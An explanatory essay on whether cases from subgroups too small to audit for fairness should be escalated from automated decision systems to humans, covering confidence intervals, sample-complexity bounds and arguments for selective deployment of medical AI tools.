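# Human review as a fallback when there is too little data on a group to show that automated decisions are fair

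## Automated decisions, small groups and what a fairness guarantee is

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely settles, a decision about a person, such as whether a bank lends to them, whether a benefits office pays their claim, or whether a scan shows a disease. *Equal Confusion Fairness* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) includes software that assists a human decision as well as software that makes one, and lists criminal risk scores, welfare fraud scores, hiring and visa applications among the uses. Many of these systems learn from records of past cases. They can serve some groups worse than others, so a careful organisation checks how often its system makes errors for each group.

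Some groups have so few people in the records, perhaps thirty, three or none, that it is impossible to check whether automated decisions about them are fair. An error rate calculated from so few people could be due to chance. One proposal is to have a human, rather than the software, decide these groups' cases.

A bank that lends to households might use a system trained on past loans to predict each applicant's chance of repaying. The system approves everyone whose predicted chance is high enough. A subgroup is any part of the population defined by one or more characteristics, such as women, or women over 65 from a particular ethnic minority.

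### Error rates and two ideas of fairness

The bank's system can approve someone who then defaults, which is a false positive, or refuse someone who would have repaid, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of people who would default that the system approves, and the false negative rate is the share of people who would repay that it refuses. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 900 would repay and 100 would default. If the system refuses 90 of the 900, its false negative rate is 10%. If it approves 30 of the 100, its false positive rate is 30%. The overall error rate is 12%, which does not show either of these rates.

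Group fairness requires some rate to be equal across groups. One version compares error rates, so that women who would repay are refused as rarely as men who would repay. Another, called statistical parity, compares approval rates. The two can conflict. If 90% of men and 70% of women would repay, a system that makes no errors has equal error rates but approves 90% of the men and 70% of the women, a gap of 20 percentage points.

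Individual fairness means treating similar people similarly, whatever group they belong to. It needs no group averages, which would help with small groups. However, Buyl and De Bie (2022) point out in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* that it requires an unbiased test of who is similar to whom, and that anyone who had such a test could build an unbiased system from it directly. Most research therefore uses group rates, which get their statistical power from pooling many people's cases and so have little of it in small groups.

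### From an observed rate to a guarantee

Suppose the bank tests its system on 50 good payers from one minority and finds that it would refuse 5 of them, an observed false negative rate of 10%. The bank wants to know the rate for the next thousand, but a different 50 could easily have produced 2 refusals or 8.

Statisticians express this slack as a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a recipe that, over many repeated samples, captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. For small samples Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend the Wilson interval, among others. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the formula, in which p is the observed rate, n the number of cases and z a constant, 1.96 for 95% confidence:

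(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.1 and n = 50 the interval runs from 4.3% to 21.4%. Good payers in this minority may face refusal less than half as often as the bank observed, or more than twice as often. The same observed rate means very different things at different sizes:

| Good payers tested | Refused | Observed rate | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 1.8% to 40.4% |
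| 50 | 5 | 10% | 4.3% to 21.4% |
| 500 | 50 | 10% | 7.7% to 12.9% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 10% | 9.2% to 10.9% |

The choice of formula for the interval matters most when data are scarce. The usual textbook formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when the observed rate is near 0 or 100%. If the system refuses none of 10 people, the textbook interval has zero width, while Wilson's runs from 0 to about 28%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with Adult, a set of US census records on which researchers train models to predict high incomes. One subgroup, girls under 18 whose race the census recorded as "Other", had two members in the test data. The textbook formula put the gap between their rate of favourable predictions and everyone else's at −20.4 to −19.2 percentage points, far too narrow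 a range for two people. A Bayesian method meant for small counts gave a range of −19.0 to +48.8.

The bank can also calculate how many cases it needs for the precision it wants. Estimating a rate p to within a margin E takes about p(1 − p)(z/E)² cases, the formula in MacEwan University's *Margin of Error and Sample Size Calculation for Proportion*. For a 10% rate, that is about 138 cases for a margin of 5 points and about 864 for a margin of 2 points. Only good payers count towards the false negative rate, and only defaulters count towards the false positive rate. If one applicant in ten defaults, the bank needs some 1,380 applicants from the one group to get 138 defaulters. Comparing two groups takes even more cases, because both rates are uncertain.

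A fairness guarantee is a statement that, with a stated probability, a measure of unfairness stays below a stated limit for a group. The bank might want to say, with 95% confidence, that the minority's false negative rate exceeds the majority's by no more than 5 points. If the majority's rate is a well-measured 10% and the minority's is based on five refusals in 50, the observed gap is zero. The bank still has no guarantee, because the minority's true rate could be 21%.

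How much this matters depends on who carries the burden of proof. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes two tests of whether a system is accurate enough for every group. The "optimist" presumes that it is unless some group's accuracy is clearly below a required floor. The "pessimist" presumes that it is not until every group's accuracy is clearly above the floor. If a system makes 45 right decisions out of 50 for a group, the paper's formula puts its accuracy for that group between roughly 83% and 97%, so the optimist would pass it against a floor of 95% and the pessimist would fail it against a floor of 85%. A fairness guarantee requires passing the pessimist's test. For a very small group, the optimist will pass almost any system and the pessimist almost none, so neither verdict depends much on how the system treats the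 group.

### How crossing characteristics empties groups

Even a bank with 100,000 past borrowers can have too little data on some subgroups, because every yes-or-no characteristic doubles the number of subgroups, and ten of them make 1,024. Himmelreich and colleagues give a European example with three yes-or-no characteristics, one with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities, which makes 2,592 subgroups, not counting age. If 100,000 borrowers were spread evenly, each subgroup would have fewer than 39. In practice they are spread unevenly, so some subgroups would have even fewer.

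Dividing people by just three characteristics can produce groups with no members. Ferrara and colleagues combined race, age and sex in COMPAS, a set of records on defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial tool had scored for their risk of reoffending. They found no Asian or Native American women under 25. In the census data, they found no Asian or Pacific Islander boys under 18. For groups that did have members, a fairness measure calculated only on people whose true outcome was favourable gave wider intervals than one calculated on everybody, because it used fewer cases.

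If the bank reports only on broad groups, with women and each ethnic minority counted separately, the averages can hide unfair treatment of people with particular combinations of characteristics. In an example constructed by Buyl and De Bie, men and women receive favourable decisions at the same 50% rate, as do lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people, but darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men receive them less often than darker-skinned men and lighter-skinned women. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. An auditor can detect it only by checking combinations of characteristics, but the groups soon become too small to show whether decisions are fair.

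Ferrara and colleagues use the term "resolution limit" for the group size below which a test cannot detect any disparity. Under their test, if a system turns down 90% of the whole population, refusing every member of a group counts as a significant disadvantage only if the group has at least 35 members. A bank with that refusal rate could therefore refuse all 30 applicants from a minority and pass. Just above the limit, the test detects only extreme results. If the system turns down half of the whole population, a group of ten needs at least nine refusals for the disadvantage to be significant. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) defines the limit more generally, as the point where the uncertainty in an estimate exceeds the disparity being measured.

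A finding of "no significant disparity" in a tiny group is therefore almost uninformative, and such a group is best described as unresolved. Evaluation software often leaves these groups out. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing how a model performs in different subgroups, lets users set a minimum group size and considers only the groups that reach it. This is statistically sensible, but it means that the people with the least evidence behind decisions about them may not appear in the audit.

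### Why the data are thin, and where

A small count in the bank's files can have three quite different causes.

The group may be rare in the population. If only a few dozen members live in the region where the bank lends, the bank cannot collect data on 864 good payers from the group, however hard it tries.

The bank may instead have under-sampled a large group. Perhaps its branches were in the wrong places to reach these people, or it turned them away for years and so holds few of their repayment histories. Himmelreich and colleagues stress that a group can look small in the data but be large in absolute numbers, and that disadvantaged groups tend to be under-represented. Lending has a version of this problem built in. A false negative rate has to count the refused applicants who would have repaid, but nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have done so. *Algorithmic Fairness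 Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, points out that the German Credit data, 1,000 loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, contain only people to whom the bank had lent.

Lastly, the files may include the people but not the characteristic that identifies them as members of the group. It is then impossible to check whether decisions about the group are fair, even if it has thousands of members. The German Credit data illustrate this too. Researchers long read applicants' sex from a column that combines sex with marital status, relying on a code table that turned out to be wrong. According to the corrected release, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), single men share a code with women who are not single, so nobody can recover an applicant's sex. In other cases, people decline to disclose the characteristic. Buyl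 and De Bie note that members of disadvantaged groups may distrust whoever is asking, and that disclosing someone's sexual orientation or gender identity can expose them to serious harm.

It also matters whether the shortage is in the training data or the test data. A developer normally splits past cases in two, trains the model on one part and measures its errors on the other. With too few training examples from a group, the model mostly learns how other people's finances predict repayment. This may harm the group, or it may do no harm if the group's finances predict repayment in much the same way. With too few test examples, nobody can tell whether the group has been harmed. The two shortages usually occur together because both parts come from the same files. Ferrara and colleagues kept a third of their data for testing, and in some of their random splits a small group had no member in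 the test part at all. With thirty borrowers from a minority, the bank would have about ten to test on. It could move more into the test part, but then the model would have fewer to learn from.

Whether a group lacks training data or test data affects what a human fallback is for. If the bank had little training data on a group but ample test data, it would know the system's error rate for that group and could repair or withdraw the system. The harder case is a group with too little test data, because the bank can't tell whether the system is fair, unfair or even unusually good for that group.

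### Three jobs for a human decision-maker

Human review can mean three things at the bank. A loan officer may decide from the application file alone, without seeing a score. The officer may instead see the system's output before deciding, as judges do when a defendant's papers include a risk score. Or the system may decide by itself, and the officer looks at the case only if the applicant appeals.

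These arrangements expose applicants to the system to different degrees. An officer who never sees the score can't be misled by its errors, though they may well make their own. An officer who sees it may catch a mistake or may defer to the score, and if they defer, the review changes nothing. Review on appeal reaches only the people who know they can appeal and do so. It is also lopsided, because a good payer whom the bank has refused has a reason to complain, while someone who has been lent more than they can repay probably won't complain until the payments fall due. Evidence that people do one of these jobs well is weak evidence that they do the others well.

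Escalation is any transfer of a case from the automated system to a human decision-maker, and the trigger is the condition that causes it. A bank might ordinarily escalate a case because the file is incomplete or the score falls near the cutoff. Under the proposal discussed here, it would escalate for a more unusual reason, which is that it cannot show that its decisions are fair to the applicant's group as a whole, even when the system's prediction for this applicant looks confident. Balashankar and Lees (2019) argued in *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention* that people should step in when no fairness guarantee is possible for a group.

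## The statistical argument for handing decisions to people

Balashankar and Lees made their case for human intervention in a four-page paper for a 2019 workshop at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. They start from the fact that dividing people by several characteristics at once soon produces groups with one member or none. A developer can collect more data on some of these groups, but for others there may be no more people to collect it from. In those cases, they argue, nobody can support a claim that a model is fair to the group, and people should intervene.

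They also wanted a way to tell when a group has too few examples. They compare this to the confidence intervals that researchers report with their estimates. Anyone who claims to have trained a fair model should be able to say how many examples from each group are needed to support that claim.

### Treating similar people similarly, with some slack

Nobody can calculate an error rate for a group with no members, so Balashankar and Lees instead use individual fairness, the idea of treating similar people similarly. Their version comes from *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (Rothblum and Yona, 2018), which relaxes a stricter version.

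Both versions need a metric, which is a rule that gives every pair of people a distance between 0 and 1. Two people who are alike in every way that matters to the decision have a distance of 0. The system gives each person x a score h(x), such as the probability of getting a loan. Under the strict version, no two people's scores may differ by more than the distance between them. Rothblum and Yona point out that a sample can't establish this, because the system could be discriminating against a few people whom the sample missed. Their relaxed version, approximate metric-fairness, requires that, for two people x and x′ picked at random,

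Pr[ |h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ ] ≤ α

Here d is the distance, γ (gamma) is the slack allowed, and α (alpha) is the share of pairs that may break the rule. Suppose the metric puts two applicants 0.10 apart and the bank's system gives them loan probabilities of 0.80 and 0.60. With γ at 0.05, their probabilities may differ by up to 0.15. They differ by 0.20, so this pair breaks the rule. With α at 1%, the system passes if a random pair has at most a 1% chance of breaking the rule.

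A small minority can suffer badly within that 1%. If it makes up 0.5% of applicants, its members appear in about 1% of random pairs, so the system could break the rule in every one of those pairs and still pass. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that their guarantee does not protect individuals or small groups.

Balashankar and Lees deal with this by applying the calculation to each subgroup separately, but the rule then compares members of a group only with each other. A bank that refused all of them would pass perfectly. Rothblum and Yona note that a model which gives everyone the same score is always metric-fair. The test can show that the bank treats minority applicants consistently among themselves, but not that it treats them like similar applicants from the majority, which is what most people have in mind when they ask about discrimination.

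### How many examples the guarantee takes

A model that satisfies the rule on the bank's past applicants may not satisfy it on future ones, especially if the bank chose the model because it did well on the past ones. The risk is greater when the bank chooses from a very flexible class of models, since some model in the class will fit almost any quirk of the sample.

Rademacher complexity measures this flexibility. Toss a coin for each of the m people in the sample, and write σᵢ = +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then find the model in the class H whose scores line up best with the coin tosses:

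R_m(H) = average of [ max over h in H of (1/m) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

The average is over many samples and many rounds of tosses. If the class contains only one model, the result is zero, because a fixed model's scores don't depend on the tosses. If the class can fit anything, in every round some model scores 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the result is one half. For many classes the complexity shrinks as the sample grows, like r/√m, where r is a constant that is larger for more flexible classes.

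Rothblum and Yona's theorem uses r to give the number of examples:

m = O( r² ln(1/δ) / (ε_α² ε_γ²) )

With this many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every model in the class that satisfies the rule on the sample with parameters α and γ also satisfies it in the whole population with slightly looser parameters, α + ε_α and γ + ε_γ. The "O" means the formula leaves out a constant multiplier.

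Both tolerances are squared because of how the proof works. A pair either breaks the rule or doesn't, so a tiny change in a score can flip the result from 0 to 1. The standard tools of sampling theory require a quantity that changes gradually, so Rothblum and Yona replace the jump with a ramp of width ε_γ. The ramp's slope, 1/ε_γ, multiplies the sampling error, which is about r/√m. To keep the product to at most ε_α, the bank needs m to be about r²/(ε_α² ε_γ²).

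Halving one tolerance multiplies the number of examples needed by 4, and halving both multiplies it by 16. A group that needed 1,000 examples with both tolerances at 0.10 would need 16,000 with both at 0.05. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% multiplies the number by only about 1.5.

Linear models multiply each of an applicant's characteristics by a weight and add the results. For these models, Balashankar and Lees use a known result that r is at most R × φ, where R is the length of the longest vector of an applicant's characteristics and φ is the length of the longest vector of weights allowed.

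### The census and credit experiments

Balashankar and Lees tried this on the Adult census records and on the German Credit data, where the task is to predict good or bad credit. They trained a separate logistic regression for each of four groups in each dataset, measured R and φ, and ranked the groups by how many examples the formula requires. They compared this ranking with one based on the number of records. In both rankings, 4 is the highest.

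| Data | Group, as labelled in the paper | Records | Rank by records | Complexity | Rank by examples required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Black women | 2,129 | 1 | 0.113 | 1 |
| Adult | White women | 8,642 | 3 | 1.002 | 3 |
| Adult | Black men | 2,616 | 2 | 2.998 | 4 |
| Adult | White men | 19,174 | 4 | 0.649 | 2 |
| German Credit | Separated men | 50 | 1 | 1.776 | 3 |
| German Credit | Separated or married women | 310 | 3 | 1.051 | 4 |
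| German Credit | Single men | 548 | 4 | 0.349 | 2 |
| German Credit | Married men | 92 | 2 | 0.001 | 1 |

In the census data, Black men have the second-fewest records but need the most examples, so Balashankar and Lees recommend collecting more data on them than on white men or white women. In the credit data, they recommend collecting more on women than on single men, and more on separated men than on married men. They found no single women in the credit data, and cite this as a case where no model, however complex, could be fully fair.

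Some of these labels are unreliable. The four census groups add up to 32,561, the size of the dataset's whole training file, but the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the data, lists five race categories. "Black" in the table therefore probably means everyone who wasn't white.

The credit labels are worse, because the original code list was faulty. The UCI Machine Learning Repository corrected it in a later release. The 310 records labelled "separated or married women" in the original list may include single men. No record uses the list's category for single women, but that is no evidence that the bank had no single women among its borrowers. Other datasets do have empty groups, as Ferrara and colleagues found in the COMPAS records, so the general point holds without this example.

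The rankings also need care because they depend on the number of records as well as the complexity in the table. The number of examples required is proportional to r², where r is the complexity multiplied by the square root of the number of records. Separated men therefore rank only third in the credit data, despite having the highest complexity. By the same formula, Black men would need about 2.7 times as many examples as white women and about 865 times as many as Black women. Married men in the credit data would need less than a millionth as many as the women.

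Differences this large come mainly from φ, the overall size of the trained model's weights, and can't plausibly reflect how hard it is to be fair to each group. Balashankar and Lees used an automatic procedure to choose how strongly to shrink the weights towards zero for each group. Judging by the figures, the weights for married men ended up so close to zero that the model gave nearly all of them the same score. Such a model is metric-fair, but only because it ignores almost everything about the applicant. The group's requirement is probably low because the procedure found little to learn from 92 records.

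### What the bound can and cannot show

The theorem gives a number of examples that is sufficient for the guarantee to hold, although Balashankar and Lees describe it as a lower bound on the number required. With fewer examples, the guarantee might still hold and another proof might show it, so falling short doesn't show that the model is unfair. They also blur this distinction in their introduction, where they write that if a group has one member or none, an accurate classifier "can never be *fair*". A bank's system could be fair to the first member of a group who ever applies, but the bank would have no way of knowing.

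Balashankar and Lees do cite a true lower bound on the number of examples needed, but it concerns accuracy. For some learning problems, no method can guarantee an error below ε in each of k groups with fewer than about dk(1 − δ)/4ε examples in total, where d measures the flexibility of the models. For the German Credit data, with d at 61, four groups, and ε and δ both at 5%, that is about 1,160 examples, and the dataset has 1,000. Their own figure is four times as high because they leave out the 4 in the denominator. The bound is for the worst case, however, and the bank's own problem may be easier.

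The missing constant also matters because, as Balashankar and Lees recognise, they can only rank the groups without it. A bank deciding which cases to escalate needs to know how many examples are enough, and it can't tell from a ranking whether 2,616 are, or whether 19,174 are.

A fuller version of Rothblum and Yona's theorem includes the constants:

ε_α = (2/ε_γ) × ( 4R̂ + (4 + 17√ln(4/δ)) / √(m − 1) )

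R̂ is the complexity of the class as measured on the sample. A bank that wanted both tolerances at 0.05 with 95% confidence would need about a billion examples, even if R̂ were zero. With both tolerances at 0.10, it would need about 63 million. No group in either dataset, including white men, comes close to either number. A bank that automated decisions only for groups that met this bound would have to send every applicant to a loan officer.

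The number is so large partly because the proof is loose and partly because the theorem covers every model in the class at once. A bank with one finished model has an easier task. It can pair off applicants from the group whom it didn't use for training and count the pairs that break the rule. The share that break it is an ordinary proportion, so the sample sizes for error rates apply. If about 10% of pairs break the rule, 138 pairs, or 276 people, are enough to estimate the rate to within 5 points. The 2,616 men in the census data would be more than enough, but the 50 separated men in the credit data make only 25 pairs, which is too few. Even if none of these pairs broke the rule, the 95% Wilson interval would run up to 13%.

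Some groups are therefore too small for a useful guarantee, but the threshold is far lower than the theorem suggests. It also depends on a metric that people accept, which neither experiment provides. Balashankar and Lees analyze only linear models and leave deep neural networks for later work, so their rankings provide little evidence about more complex systems.

### Other guarantees that leave out small groups

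Researchers have developed other guarantees that cover very many groups at once. These protect large groups well, but they all leave out the smallest groups, so they don't remove the need for a human fallback.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, proposed subgroup fairness, which limits unfairness in every group that a developer can define by combining characteristics. For each group, they take the gap between its rate and the overall rate, and multiply it by the group's share of the population:

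(group's share) × (gap in rates) ≤ limit

For a false positive or false negative rate, the share includes only the members used to calculate that rate, such as the group's good payers. Suppose the limit is 0.005. If a group's good payers make up 20% of all applicants, its false negative rate may differ from the overall rate by at most 2.5 points. Now suppose another group's good payers make up 0.3% of all applicants, and the bank refuses all of them, compared with 10% of good payers overall. The gap is 90 points, but the weighted figure is 0.0027, which is below the limit, so the system passes.

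Kearns and colleagues say that their definition allows a developer to ignore a group that is only a small fraction of the population, and that statistical estimation makes this allowance necessary. They also restrict which groups count, because no imperfect system can be fair to every possible group. It will always be unfair to the "group" made up of exactly the people it got wrong.

Weighting each gap by the group's share also reduces the number of examples needed to cover so many groups. There are 2^d groups with d yes-or-no characteristics, but a number of examples proportional to d/ε² is enough to estimate the weighted gap to within ε for every group. To get the gap itself, the bank has to divide by the group's share, which magnifies the error. If ε is 0.005 and the share is 0.3%, the estimated gap is uncertain by 167 percentage points either way and so provides no information.

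In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested a method for training models under this definition. They used four datasets, which had between 396 and 2,053 records after they cut two of them down. Models that were fair on each characteristic separately were often unfair to groups defined by combinations of characteristics, and the method could fix much of this with a modest loss of accuracy. However, they measured fairness and accuracy on the same records that they trained on, and treated those records as the whole population. This was reasonable for testing whether the method worked, but the results don't show how well the fairness would carry over to new members of a small group.

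A system that predicts probabilities is calibrated if its predictions match what happens, so that about 80% of the loan applicants given an 80% chance of repaying do repay. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues point out in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) that a system can be calibrated for a minority and still treat its members badly, by giving all of them the group's average chance of repaying. If that average is low, the bank will refuse the good payers along with the rest. Multicalibration therefore requires calibration in every one of a large collection of groups, which can include groups within the minority, such as those with steady incomes.

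Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' multicalibration guarantee only covers groups that make up at least a minimum share of the population. The number of examples sufficient for this guarantee is proportional to that share to the power −3/2, so including groups a tenth as large multiplies the number by about 32. They discuss a minority with few past loans and concede that the data "may be insufficient for multicalibration to provide meaningful guarantees".

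*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration with an average error of ε takes about ε⁻³ examples in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors. This number is both sufficient and necessary, unlike the bound that Balashankar and Lees used. Calibration for the population as a whole takes about ε⁻² examples, so halving ε multiplies the number of examples by 8 for multicalibration instead of 4. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) extends the result to predictions that involve several linked quantities, and finds that two quantities take about ε⁻⁴ examples and three take about ε⁻⁵.

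These proofs don't help small groups either, because they again weight each group's error by its size. The weighted error can never be larger than the group's share of the population. If the tolerance is 1%, any group that makes up less than 1% of the population passes, whatever the system predicts for its members. The bank could lower the tolerance, ε, to cover such groups, but the number of examples needed grows as ε⁻³, so a tolerance ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many examples.

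If the bank fixes its list of groups in advance, the rate falls to ε⁻², but with a multiplier of up to 2^k for k groups, because the groups can overlap in that many ways. For ten overlapping groups, the multiplier could be 1,024.

### The step from missing guarantees to human decisions

All of this supports the claim that statistical guarantees aren't available for very small groups, but Balashankar and Lees say little about whether people should then decide. In most of the paper, "human intervention" means correcting the sampling or gathering new data on the groups that lack it. Only the last line gives general advice: "When adequate subpopulation samples are not feasible, human intervention is advisable." They don't say what that intervention would be or mention anyone, such as a loan officer, who would take over the decision.

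The argument for escalation therefore has to be filled in. A full version might go like this:

1. An organisation should let a system decide people's cases only if it can guarantee that the system is fair to their group.
2. Such a guarantee takes a certain number of examples from the group.
3. Some groups have fewer examples than that, and nobody can collect more in time.
4. So the system should not decide these groups' cases.
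5. A human decision-maker would decide them more fairly, or at least no less fairly.
6. So a human decision-maker should decide them.

Balashankar and Lees give evidence for premises 2 and 3. Premise 2 holds for any stated level of precision, although their formula greatly overstates how much data is needed. Premise 3 is true of some groups, but others are small only in the bank's files, and for those the obvious response is to collect more data. Premise 1 is a moral claim, which sampling theory can't establish. They assert it, saying that the guarantees must be in place before anyone uses a model for safe decision-making.

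The paper omits premise 5, and its conclusion doesn't follow without it. If loan officers are less fair to the group than the system would have been, escalation makes decisions about the group less fair, however little the bank knows about the system.

The bank can't use the group's own records to fill this gap. If only thirty people from a minority apply, a loan officer makes only thirty decisions about them, so the officer's error rate is as uncertain as the system's would be. If three officers share the cases, each decides about ten. If the bank infers that its officers are probably fair to this group because they are fair to others, it could infer the same about the system. Premise 1, applied equally to people and software, would rule out the officer too, even though someone has to decide these cases.

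There are two ways to repair the argument. One is to find evidence, from groups large enough to measure, that people decide such cases more fairly than software does. The other is to explain why we should demand a guarantee of fairness from software when nobody demands one from a loan officer.

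## The moral argument for keeping poorly represented people out of automated decisions

One reason to hold medical software to a higher standard than people is that patients already have doctors. Patients who keep their existing care when a hospital introduces a new tool are no worse off, but a tool that doesn't work for them could harm them. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) build a moral argument on this comparison in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*.

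When a tool works well for most patients but badly or unpredictably for a group that hardly appears in its training data, the developer has three options. Delayed deployment means holding the tool back from everyone until it works for every group. Expedited deployment means releasing it to everyone because it works for most people. Selective deployment means releasing it only for the groups on which it works and leaving decisions about everyone else to humans.

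### The breast cancer tool

About 300,000 people a year in the United States develop breast cancer, and almost 45,000 die of it. There is one man with the disease for every 100 women. Men tend to be diagnosed later and are 35% more likely to die. Very few men take part in clinical trials, and hormonal and other biological differences make it hard to apply findings about women to men.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge used the records of almost a million women to build a tool that predicts how a patient will do under different treatments. They left men out of the data and offered the tool only for women. Vandersluis and Savulescu think this was right. Waiting until the tool worked for men would have denied many women better-informed treatment. Releasing it for both sexes would have given men predictions based on very few male cases, and bad predictions can lead to the wrong treatment.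 Adding the sparse male data might also have made the predictions for women worse. Selective deployment benefits women without changing the care men receive.

This argument depends heavily on the claim that men lose nothing. Balashankar and Lees's argument for human intervention needed the further premise that people would decide at least as fairly as the software. Vandersluis and Savulescu need only the weaker premise that the excluded group keeps what it already had. They don't have to show that doctors predict men's outcomes well, and the higher death rate among men gives little reason to think they do.

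This argument only works where humans already make the decisions. Suppose a bank has used software to score every applicant for ten years and has few experienced loan officers left. Sending a minority group's applications to those officers would change how the bank treats the group, so the bank would need some evidence that the officers do no worse than the software.

### DermAssist and the missing images of dark skin

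The second case is melanoma, a skin cancer with about 100,000 new cases and almost 8,000 deaths a year in the United States. There is one dark-skinned patient for every 30 light-skinned patients. Like men with breast cancer, dark-skinned patients tend to be diagnosed later and have worse outcomes, and their disease presents somewhat differently. Unlike men, they belong to a group with a long history of unjust treatment, in medicine and elsewhere.

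In 2020 scientists at Google published results for a system that diagnosed skin conditions about as well as dermatologists, and better than GPs or nurses. The next year the company used it in DermAssist, a smartphone app that it released in Europe for people of all skin tones. Dermatologists classify skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, where Type VI is the darkest. Only 46 of the system's 16,530 training images and 1 of its 4,146 validation images showed Type VI skin. The system covered 26 conditions, so for many of them it had no example on the darkest skin. Even if it got the one validation image right, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy on Type VI skin would run from 21% to 100%.

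Google said it gathered more data before the launch, but no figures on how the app performed in use were public when Vandersluis and Savulescu wrote, so they treat the case as a hypothetical. Their answer depends on how the app's errors affect people. The developers may have accepted many false alarms so that the app would miss fewer melanomas. If dark-skinned users get more false alarms but also see a specialist sooner and receive effective treatment, the app could still do them more good than harm. In that case everyone should have it, along with accurate information about how well it works for each group. If it harms dark-skinned users more than it helps them, for instance by wrongly reassuring people who have melanoma, there is a strong case for offering it only to light-skinned users while the developer urgently collects more data.

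Nobody can tell from one validation image which of these situations they are in. Vandersluis and Savulescu recognize that publishing the app's accuracy for each group would require the same missing data. For a very small group, then, the decision has to be made without knowing which situation applies. Vandersluis and Savulescu seem to favour exclusion, since they oppose using a tool on underrepresented people whom it *could* harm. This puts the burden of proof on the system, as Himmelreich and colleagues' pessimist does.

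Vandersluis and Savulescu favor exclusion because wrongly excluding people leaves them where they were, while wrongly including them does new damage. This is reasonable if the excluded patients can see a good dermatologist, but many can't. They acknowledge that dark-skinned patients generally have less access to health care and may particularly need a dermatology app. Even a mediocre app might be an improvement for someone who would otherwise see nobody.

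### When they would allow exclusion

They argue that selective deployment is easier to justify when it does the excluded group no additional harm, when the group can get appropriate human care, and when nobody can collect the missing data in the short or medium term. Exclusion should also be temporary, and developers must say openly whom they have excluded, why, and when they expect this to change.

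Providing good human care requires improving current practice. Vandersluis and Savulescu want clinicians to be better trained in assessing diverse patients, and human diagnosis to be subsidized and easier to get. They also suggest considering more sensitive tests for understudied groups, which would miss fewer cancers but cause more false alarms and unnecessary procedures.

Two of the proposed conditions for selective deployment are in tension, so it fits best where the data will take years to collect but will eventually arrive. If a developer could get the data in a few months, a short delay for everyone would be a reasonable choice, and the exclusion isn't temporary if the data will never come.

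It also matters why the data are missing. The Cambridge researchers had a small budget, while Google, which Vandersluis and Savulescu describe as a $1.5 trillion company, could presumably have paid for representative images. Vandersluis and Savulescu assume for the sake of argument that money alone couldn't have solved the problem quickly, but a bank that has never tried to reach a minority's neighbourhoods can't assume the same about its own records.

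Vandersluis and Savulescu warn against extending their conclusions beyond two rare conditions. They say that a disease like diabetes, which is common among darker-skinned people and gives plenty of opportunity to collect data, raises different questions. Lending differs even more, because a patient and a hospital both want an accurate prediction, while a bank uses accurate predictions partly to turn people down. An applicant who has to wait three weeks for a loan officer, when others get an answer in a minute, may lose the house she wanted to buy. The bank would therefore have to check that sending applicants to human review does them no harm.

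### Historic injustice and levelling down

One objection to selective deployment is that it gives a new benefit first to light-skinned patients, who are already better off. The lack of data on dark-skinned patients is also partly a result of past wrongs. Abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiments left many Black Americans wary of medical research, and unequal access to health care keeps people out of medical records.

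Vandersluis and Savulescu accept all of this. They also distinguish a melanoma app for light-skinned people only from an emergency room that turns dark-skinned patients away. They argue that a hospital can end such exclusion by changing its policy, whereas no policy can supply an accurate diagnostic tool if the knowledge to build one doesn't exist. They concede that the distinction isn't sharp, since the knowledge may be missing only because nobody tried hard enough to get it.

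Their main reply is that delaying the tool for everyone would be levelling down. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) defines this as achieving fairness by making every group worse off, or by bringing the better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served. For example, if a system finds 95% of cancers in one group and 80% in another, a developer can close the gap by lowering the first group's rate to 80%. According to the paper, many popular methods for improving fairness have this effect. It advises researchers to report how well a system performs for each group as well as the gap between groups.

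A critic who objects to making any group wait would have to withhold the breast cancer tool from tens of thousands of women because it doesn't work for a small number of men. Vandersluis and Savulescu doubt that many people would accept this. The critic could limit the objection to groups that have suffered historic injustice, but men of African descent belong to such a group and are more likely than white men to get breast cancer. To be consistent, the critic might still have to withhold the tool from women, or at least from more advantaged women.

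The critic could instead set these overlaps aside and compare whole groups. Women may then go first because they are generally worse off than men, but light-skinned patients may not, because they are generally better off than dark-skinned patients. Vandersluis and Savulescu agree that the worse-off group should have priority in each case. They turn to the philosopher Derek Parfit to consider how much priority it should have.

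On Parfit's priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but a large enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh it. Someone who values equality for its own sake can see at least something good in taking a tool away from women even if no man gains, but on the priority view there is nothing good about it, because nobody is better off.

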